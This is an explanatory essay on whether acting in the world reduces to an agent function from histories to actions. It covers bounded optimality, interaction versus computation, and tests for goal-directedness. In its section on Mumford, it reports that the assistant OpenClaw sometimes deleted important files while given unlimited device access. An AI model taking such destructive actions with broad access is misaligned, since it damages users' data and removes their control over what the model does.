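# Does acting in the real world reduce to processing inputs and outputs?

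## The claim and the terms needed to state it

In artificial intelligence, the usual textbook definition of an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The definition covers a thermostat as well as a person. It suggests the view that acting in the world is just responding to information with behaviour, and that a shopkeeper differs from a thermostat only in how complicated the relation between information and behaviour is. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. On this view, it already does the same sort of thing as the shopkeeper and lacks only the connections to its surroundings, which engineers can supply.

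For example, the owner of a small café might connect a language model to a webcam above the milk shelf and to a stream of social media posts from the neighbourhood. The model can message the staff and order from a dairy, and the owner has told it to keep enough milk in stock without much waste. People who disagree about whether this model can do an employee's work often disagree about several things at once, and a few terms help to separate these disagreements.

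### The café as a function

An *observation* is whatever reaches the model through its input channel at one step, here a webcam frame or a post. An *action* is whatever the model sends out at one step, such as an order for twenty cartons or a message to the barista. Sending nothing also counts as an action. The *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment. Suppose Thursday's frame shows four cartons and the model does nothing. A post then announces a street festival on Saturday, and the model orders twenty cartons. Friday's frame still shows four. That frame alone would be a reason to order, but together with the history it shows only that the delivery has not arrived.

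The *agent function* is the mapping from each possible history to an action:

aₜ = f(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here o₁ is the first observation, a₁ is the action that follows it, and aₜ is the action at step t. If the system chooses partly at random, as language models usually do when they generate text, f gives a probability for each possible action instead of picking a single action. The function covers every history that could occur, including many that never will, such as one in which the café floods. A thermostat also has an agent function, a very simple one that depends only on the latest temperature.

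The *agent program* is the physical or software process that computes this function on a particular machine. Different programs can compute the same function. One program might look up each history in an enormous table, while another estimates how much milk the café uses per hour. If both would send the same order after every possible history, they have the same agent function.

The webcam and the dairy form a *closed loop* because the model's orders change what later frames show. The festival announcement would have arrived whatever the model ordered, so the posts are a *passive feed*, a stream that the receiver's actions do not affect. If the owner cuts the link to the dairy and the staff ignore the model's messages, the webcam also becomes a passive feed, even though the camera is unchanged.

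What counts as an input or an output depends on where we draw the *boundary* between agent and world. If we draw it around the model alone, an observation is a string of tokens (the units into which software splits text, images and sound before a language model processes them) and an action is more text. If we draw it around the model, the webcam and the ordering software together, an observation is light on a lens and an action is an order that reaches the dairy. Both descriptions are correct. But if the ordering software turns "20" into "200", the error is bad luck in the outside world under the narrow boundary and the agent's own mistake under the wide one.

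### Three claims

The *descriptive claim* is that every agent's behaviour can be described as an agent function. This claim is weak because an agent function records failure as exactly as success. It holds whether the café model keeps the shelf full, orders four hundred cartons or never sends anything. It also doesn't settle what makes something an agent. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agent" to mean a system with a certain internal architecture. Under such a definition, the table and the program that estimates consumption could have identical agent functions, yet one of them might not be an agent. Someone who defines agency this way can still accept the descriptive claim.

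The *sufficiency claim*, which is much stronger, is that a capable model becomes a real-world agent once someone connects it to rich inputs and to controls. A function that would run the milk supply well exists, since a competent café owner's behaviour is an example of one, but this model may not compute that function or anything near it. Suppose the model orders twenty cartons on Thursday, receives another camera frame showing four cartons five minutes later, orders twenty more, and keeps doing this until the dairy closes. The camera and the ordering system both work, and the behaviour can still be described as an agent function. The example is therefore a reason to reject the sufficiency claim, at least for this model, but not the descriptive claim.

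The *engineering claim* is that the remaining obstacles are bandwidth, cost, access and integration, and that no new idea is needed. The owner might believe this without believing in sufficiency, thinking that the model is not good enough as it stands but that a programmer could fix the repeated orders in an afternoon. Someone else might reject both claims and think that nobody knows how to build a system that recognises when an unfamiliar situation calls for something new. That person could still accept that such a system, if it existed, would have an agent function.

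A familiar argument conflates the descriptive claim with the engineering claim. Its premise is that people also turn inputs into outputs (the descriptive claim), and its conclusion is that a language model with a camera faces only engineering problems (the engineering claim). The conclusion follows only if known methods can find the right function, or one close enough, with an acceptable amount of resources. Most of the real disagreement is about this further premise.

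### Engineering barriers and conceptual barriers

An *engineering barrier* is an obstacle for which people know the kind of solution needed, and that solution takes money or time. If the webcam is too coarse to show the date on a carton, the owner can buy a better one. A *conceptual barrier* is an obstacle for which nobody can specify what a solution would be. A barrier still counts as an engineering barrier if removing it would cost more than anyone will ever pay. A conceptual barrier becomes an engineering barrier once somebody works out what to build.

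Supplying the missing input perfectly and checking whether the failure disappears helps to sort particular failures. In the café, an employee could replace the webcam by typing in the exact number of cartons and their dates at every step. If the model then orders sensibly, the problem was in the camera or the processing of its images, but if it keeps repeating orders, a better camera would not fix the problem.

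In this test, perfect input means a complete and accurate report of what the channel could carry. It excludes advice, because an employee who types "order twenty cartons now" has taken over the system's job. A failure that persists despite perfect input is not necessarily conceptual. The fault lies in what the system does with its input, but someone may still be able to specify a remedy. For example, the repeated orders can be addressed by having the model reread its own past orders before it places a new one.

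Early attempts to build agents out of language models provide an example of each outcome. In spring 2023, the forum post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* predicted that the internet would be full of programs like Auto-GPT within about a year. These programs ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, in which the model split a goal into subtasks, worked on them with the help of other software, and checked its progress. According to a later follow-up beneath the post, progress was slower for two main reasons. First, agents read web pages badly because the code behind many pages is a mess, and developers lost time on workarounds until cleaner input, in the form of an image of the page, solved the problem. Second, the models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than the forecast had assumed. No change to the input would have solved this, but it was not a lasting conceptual barrier either,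 because developers later found and applied specialised training that fixed it.

### The case for connecting a model

The optimistic argument is older than these programs. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a sceptical essay, attributes a version of it to two online writers, gwern and bmk, among others. The argument's first step is that developers can keep lowering a language model's prediction error with more computing power and data, without any conceptual advance except perhaps in hardware. This is nearly the same as the engineering claim, applied to the model itself. The essay itself predicts that language models will remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, though they might one day serve as parts of a general artificial intelligence.

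A 2020 proposal, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, works out the connections in detail. It starts from the idea that a program cannot predict text very well without a model of what the text is about, so a good enough language model contains a usable model of the world. A surrounding program gives the language model a goal and prompts it in plain words to list the available actions and predict what would follow from each. A search procedure like those used in Go programs explores many such imagined sequences and picks the most promising action. The language model breaks a broad action, such as finding the cheapest supplier, into smaller ones, and a written summary of past observations serves as memory. An input module turns camera images, screenshots or web pages into text, and the language model translates the chosen actions into code or key presses.

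The proposal treats the design of the input module as a side issue, on the grounds that many designs would work. This is a reasonable argument that input and output are engineering problems. It gives less support to the sufficiency claim, because the design adds a goal, a search procedure and a memory to the model, which would be unnecessary if connections were enough. The proposal also rests on an open assumption that later models would represent the world far better than GPT-3 did, and is presented as a thought experiment for that reason.

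A forum exchange about chess illustrates how much an input module does. One participant said it is not difficult to connect a chess-playing network to a vision network so that it can play from pictures of the board. Another replied that this makes two systems, plus code that translates the output of one into a format the other can use. If the pictures went straight to the chess network, it could do nothing with them, because it was never trained on pictures. A third participant preferred to think of specialised networks as pieces of a brain and to credit the intelligence to the whole.

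The participants agree on the facts but draw the boundary in different places. If the boundary goes around everything, there is one agent that looks at boards and plays chess. But chess is a favourable example, because a board has sixty-four squares, each empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece, so the author of the connecting code knows exactly what the vision network has to report. (A single picture still doesn't show whose turn it is or whether a king has already moved. That information is in the game's history.) There is no such list of possibilities for the milk shelf in the café. A module that reports "four cartons" omits that one of them is leaking, and somebody had to decide, before the leak, what was worth reporting. If the module can leave that decision to a capable model, the chess example carries over to the café. Otherwise, whoever writes the connecting code has to solve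 a good part of the problem.

### The case against

Under the 2023 post, one commenter accepted that sensors exist but argued that they were never the difficulty, because self-driving cars had trouble however good their sensors were. The commenter said the hurdle was improvised action, which means avoiding many different dangers in a situation one only partly understands. The commenter compared a system that answers hard questions correctly 80 per cent of the time with one that makes simple judgements correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time and has a fallback when it errs.

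The difference between 80 and 99.9 per cent accuracy grows when a task takes many judgements. If a task takes twenty independent judgements in a row and a single error ruins it, a system that is right 80 per cent of the time completes about 1 task in 100, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time completes about 98. This calculation somewhat overstates the objection, because in a closed loop an agent can often notice an error and correct it. The post's defender proposed doing this with an outer program that calls several networks to check the work. The commenter answered that people had tried such checking for years, without neural networks, and had not shown that it was enough. As a further reason for doubt, the commenter suspected that a machine can learn to act in a complex situation only from a nearly complete model of it, which a board game provides and a street may not.

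Others deny the sufficiency claim outright. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues against trying to build general intelligence from large networks that handle several modalities, meaning kinds of data such as text, images and sound. It predicts that this strategy will not produce human-level sensorimotor reasoning, which links what one senses to how one moves. Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who founded AMI Labs, told an audience at Brown University in April 2026 that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026). Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his conclusion that machines need a new approach to reach human-like intelligence. LeCun thinks most of the field is building the wrong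 thing, but he has a candidate for that new approach, so he is not describing a conceptual barrier for machines in general, as defined above.

A 2025 essay argues more specifically that language models have no stream of sense data against which to check their predictions, that their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while they are in use, and that they have nothing of their own to keep alive. The café setup answers the first objection, since the model can compare Saturday's frame with what it predicted on Thursday. It leaves the weights fixed, and adding more webcams would not change that. The essay also objects that the existing workarounds use far too much computing power. That alone would be an engineering barrier, but the essay also holds that no workaround of this kind leads to real agency. In *AI doom highlights*, a collection of replies to the essay, one reader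 answers that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and a score strengthens the ones that worked, will select for agency because agency is useful for the tasks people want done. The reader argues that evolution produced agency in humans for the same reason.

The mathematician David Mumford gives the fullest recent statement of the sceptical side in *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026). He writes that language models have no senses and that their training texts describe vast numbers of different worlds, so even the phrase "real world" means nothing to them. In his account of the human brain, the back of the cortex handles the senses and keeps a model of the surroundings, while the frontal lobe handles movement and planning. The long-distance connections between these regions mature slowly, with spurts in the first five years and in adolescence, and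 the ability to make complex plans matures with them. Mumford likens today's devices and language models to a brain without a frontal lobe, since they supply what a user requests but start nothing themselves.

Two of his examples closely resemble the café. Users give OpenClaw, an assistant program, unlimited access to their devices so that it can answer emails and arrange meetings. It was mostly helpful, but it sometimes deleted important files or replied in the wrong tone, and cautious users began running it on a separate laptop. In the other example, the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. An employee jokingly asked for a one-inch cube of tungsten. Claude treated this as a sign of general demand and ordered a stock of cubes, which did not sell and, according to Mumford, bankrupted its account.

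These examples are hard to reconcile with his opening remark that language models have not yet made decisions affecting the real world, because deleting files and spending money are such decisions. They do count against the sufficiency claim. Claude received the request for the cube intact, so a perfect transcript would have changed nothing. Its mistake was to infer from one customer's request that many others would want the same thing. This may not reveal a conceptual barrier, since a rule limiting stock to confirmed orders would have prevented the loss, and better training might have prevented the inference.

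Mumford believes the remedy must be more fundamental than rules, and he sketches one. A single central language model would serve as the body, with many separate agents attached, each placed in its own workplace and trained to choose actions there. He calls this a Shesha architecture, after the many-headed serpent of Hindu mythology. He doubts that deep learning, the method behind language models, is suited to planning, and thinks LeCun's design might be. In that design, one network compresses each camera image into a short code, and another predicts the next code from the current one and an action. The system can then search for the most efficient series of actions that leads from a starting image to a desired one.

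Mumford can say roughly what to build, but he is much less sure how to train it, and he suggests that the biggest issue may be data for the parts that plan. Programs learned games by playing against themselves, and robots might learn from videos of people at work. For dealing with colleagues, he can point only to novels, and he leaves open whether anyone could turn them into useful training. The reader who trusted reinforcement learning faces the same problem, because that method needs something to score each action, and nobody scores most of what happens in an office.

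## What the agent function captures and what it would cost to write down

The descriptive claim holds for a simple reason, which is easiest to see by starting with a very simple agent and adding to it. Consider a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 °C and off otherwise. Its agent function fits in a table with two rows:

| Latest observation | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 20 °C | Heating on |
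| 20 °C or above | Heating off |

An agent with memory, learning or random choices needs a much larger table, but a table can still describe it.

### From two rows to a learning agent

A heater that followed the two-row table would switch on and off constantly when the room was close to 20 °C. Many thermostats avoid this by turning the heating on below 19 °C, turning it off above 21 °C and leaving it as it was in between. At 20 °C, what such a thermostat does depends on its previous action, which is part of the history. In a table with one row for each possible history, the rows that end at 20 °C contain "on" if the heating was on at the previous step and "off" if it was off.

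Nobody builds a thermostat by storing all of these rows, since one bit of memory does the same job. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, describe agents of this kind with two functions. The *state-update function* u takes the agent's previous state, its last action and the new observation, and returns a new state. The *policy* π takes the state and returns a probability for each action:

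sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

P(aₜ = a) = π(a | sₜ)

The state includes everything inside the agent that can change, such as its memory and any numbers it has learned. The thermostat has two states, "on" and "off". Its u switches the state to "on" below 19 °C, switches it to "off" above 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Its π outputs the current state as the action.

The descriptive claim follows from applying u repeatedly. At the first step there is no earlier action, so s₁ depends only on the starting state s₀ and on o₁. Then s₂ depends on s₁, a₁ and o₂, and therefore on s₀, o₁, a₁ and o₂. In the same way, sₜ depends only on s₀ and the history. The policy turns sₜ into probabilities over actions, so each history determines those probabilities, and the agent function is this mapping from histories to probabilities.

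Conversely, any agent function can in principle be split into a u and a π if we let the state be the entire history and let u append the latest action and observation. Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, treats policies over histories as this special case and points out that agents can update their memories differently and still behave identically. A real machine cannot store an ever-growing history, so Abel and colleagues use the term *bounded agent* for an agent with finitely many possible states.

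A system that learns still has one fixed agent function, even though its behavior changes, because the function takes the whole history as input. Suppose a thermostat records how quickly the room cools overnight and starts heating earlier after three cold nights. At five o'clock on Monday morning it does nothing, and at the same hour and temperature on Thursday it turns the heating on. Thursday's history includes three cold nights that Monday's does not, so the two mornings correspond to different rows of the same unchanged table. In terms of u and π, the learned numbers are part of the state and the learning rule is part of u. Abel and colleagues note that this description covers every agent implemented by the time they wrote, including DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, and MuZero, which learned Go and chess without receiving the rules.

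The history has to include the agent's own actions because the agent may act randomly. Suppose a thermostat flips a coin on Monday morning to decide whether it will heat the room whenever the room is at 20 °C that week. On Monday, the probability of heating at 20 °C is one half. On Tuesday, it is 1 if the thermostat heated at 20 °C on Monday and 0 if it did not. A mapping from temperatures alone would give one half on both days, which describes a thermostat that flips a new coin every morning.

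The coin in this example affects the state and not just the policy. Abel and colleagues allow randomness only in the policy, and they acknowledge that their deterministic update is less expressive than a random one would be. An agent function exists in either case. With a random update, the history hₜ no longer fixes the state, but it still fixes a probability for each state, and averaging the policy over those probabilities gives

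f(a | hₜ) = Σₛ P(sₜ = s | hₜ) π(a | s)

The agent's surroundings can be described by the same kind of function, with inputs and outputs swapped. In the café, orders and messages go into the environment, and camera frames and posts come out, with probabilities that depend on everything that happened before. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, defines an environment as an unrestricted mapping from a history and an action to probabilities over the next observation, and notes that it is the same type of thing as an agent. A player's opponent in a game, for instance, is part of the player's environment. The dairy and the weather also have agent functions, so having one doesn't distinguish an agent from what it acts on.

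This assumes that someone has drawn the boundary between the agent and its environment and divided time into steps. Anything that affects the agent without passing through its input channel appears as randomness. If the café model's server sometimes overheats and drops an order, the agent function can give only the average probability that an order goes out, although someone in the server room could predict better. The function is still correct, but it may predict poorly on a particular afternoon.

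### Whether interaction is more than computing a function

Computing a function usually means receiving an input, working on it and returning an output. A system that runs a milk supply, by contrast, receives most of its input after it has started to act, and some of that input arrives because of how it acted. In 1997, Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued from this difference that interaction is more powerful than algorithms.

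Wegner compared interactive systems with the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on a tape. In the standard account, the whole input is on the tape before the machine starts. An interactive system receives more input while it runs, and whoever supplies that input can wait to see what the system does first. They can always add something that is not on a tape written in advance, however long the tape is. Wegner concluded that no Turing machine can reproduce the behaviour of an interactive machine. In *Interactive foundations of computing*, he added that computable functions cannot model real-world behaviour because they leave out time.

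In one of his examples, a person who cannot play chess faces two masters at once, playing White against one and Black against the other. The person copies each master's moves onto the other board and is certain to score one point out of two. The agent function is about as simple as possible, since each action repeats the latest observation. A mapping over histories describes it fully, but that mapping contains no knowledge of chess, because the masters supply all of the skill.

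In *Are there new models of computation*, Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) reply to a later version of the argument by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach. They imagine a computer that someone teaches by typing at it, while a device records every keystroke on paper tape. At the end of the computer's working life, the tape is fed to a second, identical computer, which goes through the same states and produces the same outputs. They conclude that the difference between typed input and input on a tape is trivial. They also show how to turn an ordinary Turing machine into one of Wegner's interactive machines. The machine has separate input, output and working tapes, and they change its rules so that instead of halting, it returns to its starting state and reads more input. The working tape keeps what earlier rounds left there, and the result is still a Turing machine, though it never has to stop.

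Cockshott and Michaelson concede to Wegner that the distinction between isolated and interactive machines has some practical validity where information is concerned. Suppose a computer starts with a blank disk and a program of 2^19 bits (64 kilobytes) and receives no input. However long it runs, everything it writes to the disk or sends out can contain at most 2^19 + 1 bits of information, measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. A computer with a keyboard or a camera has no such limit, because the outside world keeps adding information.

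The replay argument is also limited because the recording cannot exist until the first computer has finished. The teacher chose what to type after seeing how that computer responded. Suppose we record a week of frames from the café and play them to a second model that orders ten cartons where the first ordered twenty. The frames will still show twenty cartons arriving. A recording can stand in for the café only while the second model does exactly what the first did.

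Wegner is partly right, even if a mapping over histories describes the agent. The agent applies the mapping at every step, not once to a complete input, and the row it uses next depends on how its surroundings responded to its last action. The agent function alone therefore doesn't determine what will happen. This may be the part of Wegner's argument worth keeping. *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, criticizes every argument Wegner gives for his main thesis but still finds a good idea in it.

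The descriptive claim holds whichever side is right about Turing machines. A mathematical function is any assignment of outputs to inputs, whether or not it can be computed. Even if interacting machines could do something that no Turing machine can, a function from histories to probabilities over actions would still describe their behaviour.

Wegner's complaint about time is harder to dismiss. A physical agent takes time to choose an action, but the function only pairs the action with the history. We can include this time by tying each step to the clock and counting "nothing yet" as an action, as Majeed does for an agent that is still thinking while its environment keeps changing. The function then shows when an order is late, but it doesn't help anyone compute the right order before the dairy closes.

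### The size of the table

A table with one row per history would be enormous even for a single cheap camera. Take a camera with 640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits of colour per pixel and 30 frames per second:

640 × 480 × 24 ≈ 7.4 million bits per frame

7.4 million × 30 ≈ 221 million bits per second

221 million × 3,600 ≈ 8 × 10^11 bits per hour

Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(8 × 10^11) possible one-hour sequences of frames. This is about 10^(2.4 × 10^11), a number with about 240 billion digits. By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Shorter histories hardly add to the total, because each further frame multiplies the number of possible histories by about 10^(2.2 million).

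Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use the same camera in the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, where it belongs to an automated taxi. They arrive at more than 10^(2.5 × 10^11) rows for an hour's driving. The difference comes from rounding, and although it is an absurdly large factor in itself, it makes no difference to the conclusion that nobody could store the table. (The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine run by such a table in order to ask whether the right behaviour is enough for intelligence.)

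Nearly all of these sequences are visual noise that no café would produce, and a language model receives far less than 221 million bits a second because other software first compresses the video into tokens. But the table would be too large to write down even if the input were compressed much further. Suppose a perfect sensor replaced the camera and reported only the number of cartons, from 0 to 20, once a minute. There would be 21^60 possible one-hour histories, or about 10^79, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. After two hours there would be more than 10^158.

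A short program can fill in all of those rows. For example, "order twenty cartons if fewer than six are left and no order is outstanding" needs only one bit of memory, to record whether an order is outstanding. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, discuss a similar problem in programs that plan by listing every possible state of the world. Their example is an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Six features describe its situation: its location, which has five possible values, the lab's tidiness, which has five degrees, and four true-or-false facts, such as whether there is mail in the user's mailbox. That gives 5 × 5 × 2^4 = 400 states, and each further true-or-false feature doubles the number. They recommend representations that exploit regularities in the problem, so that the program never has to go through the states one by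 one.

Most functions have no regularities to exploit. If the café system has only two actions, ordering and waiting, there are about 2^(10^79) ways to fill in the one-hour table for the carton sensor. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) counts 2^(2^26) programs that fit into a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, where 2^26 is about 67 million. Almost none of the possible functions therefore has a program that fits. More memory would not change this much, since even a trillion times as many bits is far fewer than 10^79. Useful functions may still fit, because they are not picked at random. A good café owner's behaviour is evidence that at least one fits into something the size of a brain.

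### What universal approximation theorems leave open

Neural networks seem to offer a way around the table, because mathematicians have proved that they can approximate almost any function. By the usual theorem, for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, there is a network whose output stays within that margin throughout that range. People sometimes combine this with the descriptive claim to argue that, because the brain computes some function and a network can approximate any function, a network can do whatever the brain does.

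In a conversation reproduced in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, Ben Chugg of the podcast *Increments* accepts that this is technically true. But he objects that the network often has to be exponentially large, and that the theorem guarantees only that some suitable network exists. It doesn't establish anything about the networks people are actually building.

A simple construction shows where the exponential size comes from. Divide the range of each input into ten slices, and give each combination of slices its own group of units in the network. Two inputs need 100 groups. A single frame from the camera above has 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 colour values, so it needs 10^921,600 groups, and the network is a lookup table again. Other constructions need far fewer units if the function is smooth or has other helpful structure. Networks that recognise objects in photographs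 are small enough to run on a phone, so many functions that people care about evidently have such structure. The theorem gives no way to tell whether a competent café manager's function has it too.

Even if a small enough network exists, training still has to find it. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit a set of examples, but two networks can give the same outputs on every example and different outputs on most other histories. A year of the café's records is a single long history, which may not include a street festival in the same week as a strike at the dairy. What the trained network does in such a week depends on the training data, the training method and the network's design. Chugg thinks the discussion should be about these details. His objection removes one argument for the engineering claim, but it is not an argument against the claim. An optimist can still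 appeal to how well training has worked in practice.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian respond to the gap between functions and programs by changing what counts as the best agent. They begin with the traditional ideal. Let V(f, E) be the expected value of the outcome when an agent with function f acts in a set of environments E. A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest value:

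f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f

Here "argmax" means the choice that makes V largest. This ideal does not depend on any machine, and usually no machine can achieve it. For example, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. In a tournament, the clock is part of the program's environment, so the program would lose on time. Its agent function is therefore not the best one, even though it computes the best moves.

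A function is *computable* if some program eventually returns the right output. Russell and Subramanian call a function *feasible* for a machine M if some program running on M produces each action at the moment when the function calls for it. Far fewer functions are feasible than computable. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program that its machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M

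A bounded-optimal program always exists, because the machine can hold only finitely many programs and at least one of them must do at least as well as all the others. But it can be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they don't yet have the bounded-optimal chess program for their 8-megabyte computer.

A numerical example from their paper shows how the answer depends on the deadline. An agent has three decision procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and gives a decision worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent then acts on the best decision it has completed. The 7-second procedure finishes in time in 30 per cent of cases, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes in time in half of all cases,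 so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no way of running the procedures one after another does better. If the agent knew that it had the full ten seconds, the 7-second procedure would be best. That procedure would also be best with the random deadline if the machine were twice as fast, because its expected value would be about 0.46, compared with about 0.38 for the 5-second procedure.

Russell and Subramanian applied the same reasoning to a model of a mail-sorting machine, which has to route each letter before the next one arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of procedures performed about 7 per cent better than the best single procedure, without any extra computing power.

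They also define a weaker standard, which makes one version of the engineering claim precise. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if, in sufficiently complex environments, it can match every other program's worst-case results when given a machine that is faster or larger by some fixed factor. If the café model ran such a program and the factor were modest, its owner would be right to think that the model lacked only better hardware.

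Uncertainty about the deadline is an obstacle of this kind. A program can first run the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best one for two seconds, then four, eight, and so on. In the example with three procedures, this program does at least as well as one designed for the actual distribution of deadlines if it runs on a machine four times as fast.

These results assume that the agent already has good procedures to choose from. Russell and Subramanian also consider learning the procedures from experience. They prove that, with high probability, the value of the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε_q, where ε limits how far each learned procedure is from the best one with the same running time, and ε_q limits the error in estimating how good each procedure is. The proof requires a learning algorithm that reliably gets within ε of the best procedure,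 and nobody has shown that training a large neural network does this for a task like running a café. The result also applies only to tasks that start afresh after each decision. Sorting letters roughly meets this condition, but running a café doesn't, because milk ordered on Thursday affects how much is in stock on Saturday.

The descriptive claim therefore rules out little except an agent whose actions depend on future observations. It leaves open which functions a program of practical size can compute in time to act, and whether training would find such a program.

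## When a mapping counts as pursuing a goal

A rock on the café counter has an agent function that maps any light or heat it receives to doing nothing. A robot that carries milk from the storeroom to the shelf also has an agent function, but most people would say that only the robot is pursuing a goal. Either the robot's mapping has some feature that the rock's lacks, or the difference lies outside the mapping.

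### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defined purpose without mentioning minds. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as aimed at a final condition in which the moving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that steers towards a ship fits this definition. Although a clock's maker had a purpose, the clock's own behaviour isn't purposeful because its hands don't move towards any final condition.

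They gave special attention to purposeful behaviour that uses *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal corrects the next movement. A snake striking at a frog has a goal but no feedback, because the strike is over before the snake could correct it. A cat chasing a mouse uses feedback and also predicts, since it runs towards where the mouse will be.

This standard is easy to meet. A thermostat meets it, because the gap between the actual and the desired temperature determines what it does next. So does the robot in the essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, whose program looks for anything blue and fires a laser at it. According to the essay, the robot only does what its program specifies and isn't minimising anything, although anyone watching would think it wants to get rid of blue things. If somebody covers its camera with a lens that inverts colours, it fires at yellow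 objects and does nothing about the lens. A defender of the feedback view can reply that in its usual surroundings the robot does control the number of blue objects, with zero as the target. The two descriptions predict the same shots until the lens goes on, but after that only the description of the program predicts them correctly.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made successful prediction the criterion. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. In one of Dennett's examples, a lectern is treated as believing it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we can predict that without attributing beliefs and desires to it.

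*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three further cases. Wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why a stone follows a parabola, because many other paths also lead there. For a thermostat, the rule "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a very long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

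### Why every mapping maximises something

Economists describe goals with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent maximises expected utility if it chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. One could define a goal-directed system as one that maximises expected utility.

According to a well-known argument, rational agents must pursue goals. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. A trader can give this person a cherry for their apple, a banana for the cherry and the original apple for the banana, and collect three pennies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people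 who worry about AI have concluded that a very capable system would have consistent preferences and would therefore pursue goals.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to this inference. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his objection to two premises: any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The first premise rests on a simple construction. Take any agent function f and give each complete history h a utility:

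U(h) = 1 if every action in h is one that f could have produced at that point

U(h) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows f always produces a history worth 1, the highest possible value. The construction works for the rock, a robot with a random number generator connected to its motors, and the café model that keeps repeating its orders.

Awarding one point for each action that matches f can reward the agent for departing from f. If f makes the agent switch itself off on Friday, the agent could collect more points by departing from f once and staying on. Scoring the whole history at once avoids this problem.

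The consistency conditions rule out more behavior if utility can depend only on results, such as how much milk is on the shelf at closing time. In that case, someone who pays three pennies to end up with the same apple has clearly lost out. But if utility can depend on the whole history, this person may value trading in circles. Restricting utility to results is an assumption the theorem doesn't include.

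The assumption may still be reasonable for AI systems, since developers often train them by rewarding results, and such training would weed out a program that wasted its money in this way. Grace (2021) makes the related point that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. But these arguments are about how people build systems and which ones survive, so supporting them requires evidence about training.

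The constructed utility function also predicts nothing beyond what f already predicts, because nobody can write it down without knowing f. By contrast, the description "it wants to win at Go" is useful because it is much shorter than the mapping it describes.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg turn this difference into a calculation. A *device* description specifies directly what the system does in each situation. An *agent* description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes a best action for reaching it. The observer considers many descriptions of each type and works out how probable the observed actions would be under each. Let M_d be the weighted average of these probabilities over all device descriptions, and M_g the weighted average over all agent descriptions. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

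P(agent | what the system did) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. It takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, which the observer doesn't know. A device reacts only to its own last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, so there are 4^24 (about 3 × 10^14) possible deterministic devices.

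The table gives the negative logarithm of M_d and M_g for four of their trajectories. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
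| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that took 66 steps still counts as an agent, so the test doesn't require competence. Neither hypothesis explains random movement well, but the device hypothesis explains it slightly better and ends up with a probability of 92 per cent.

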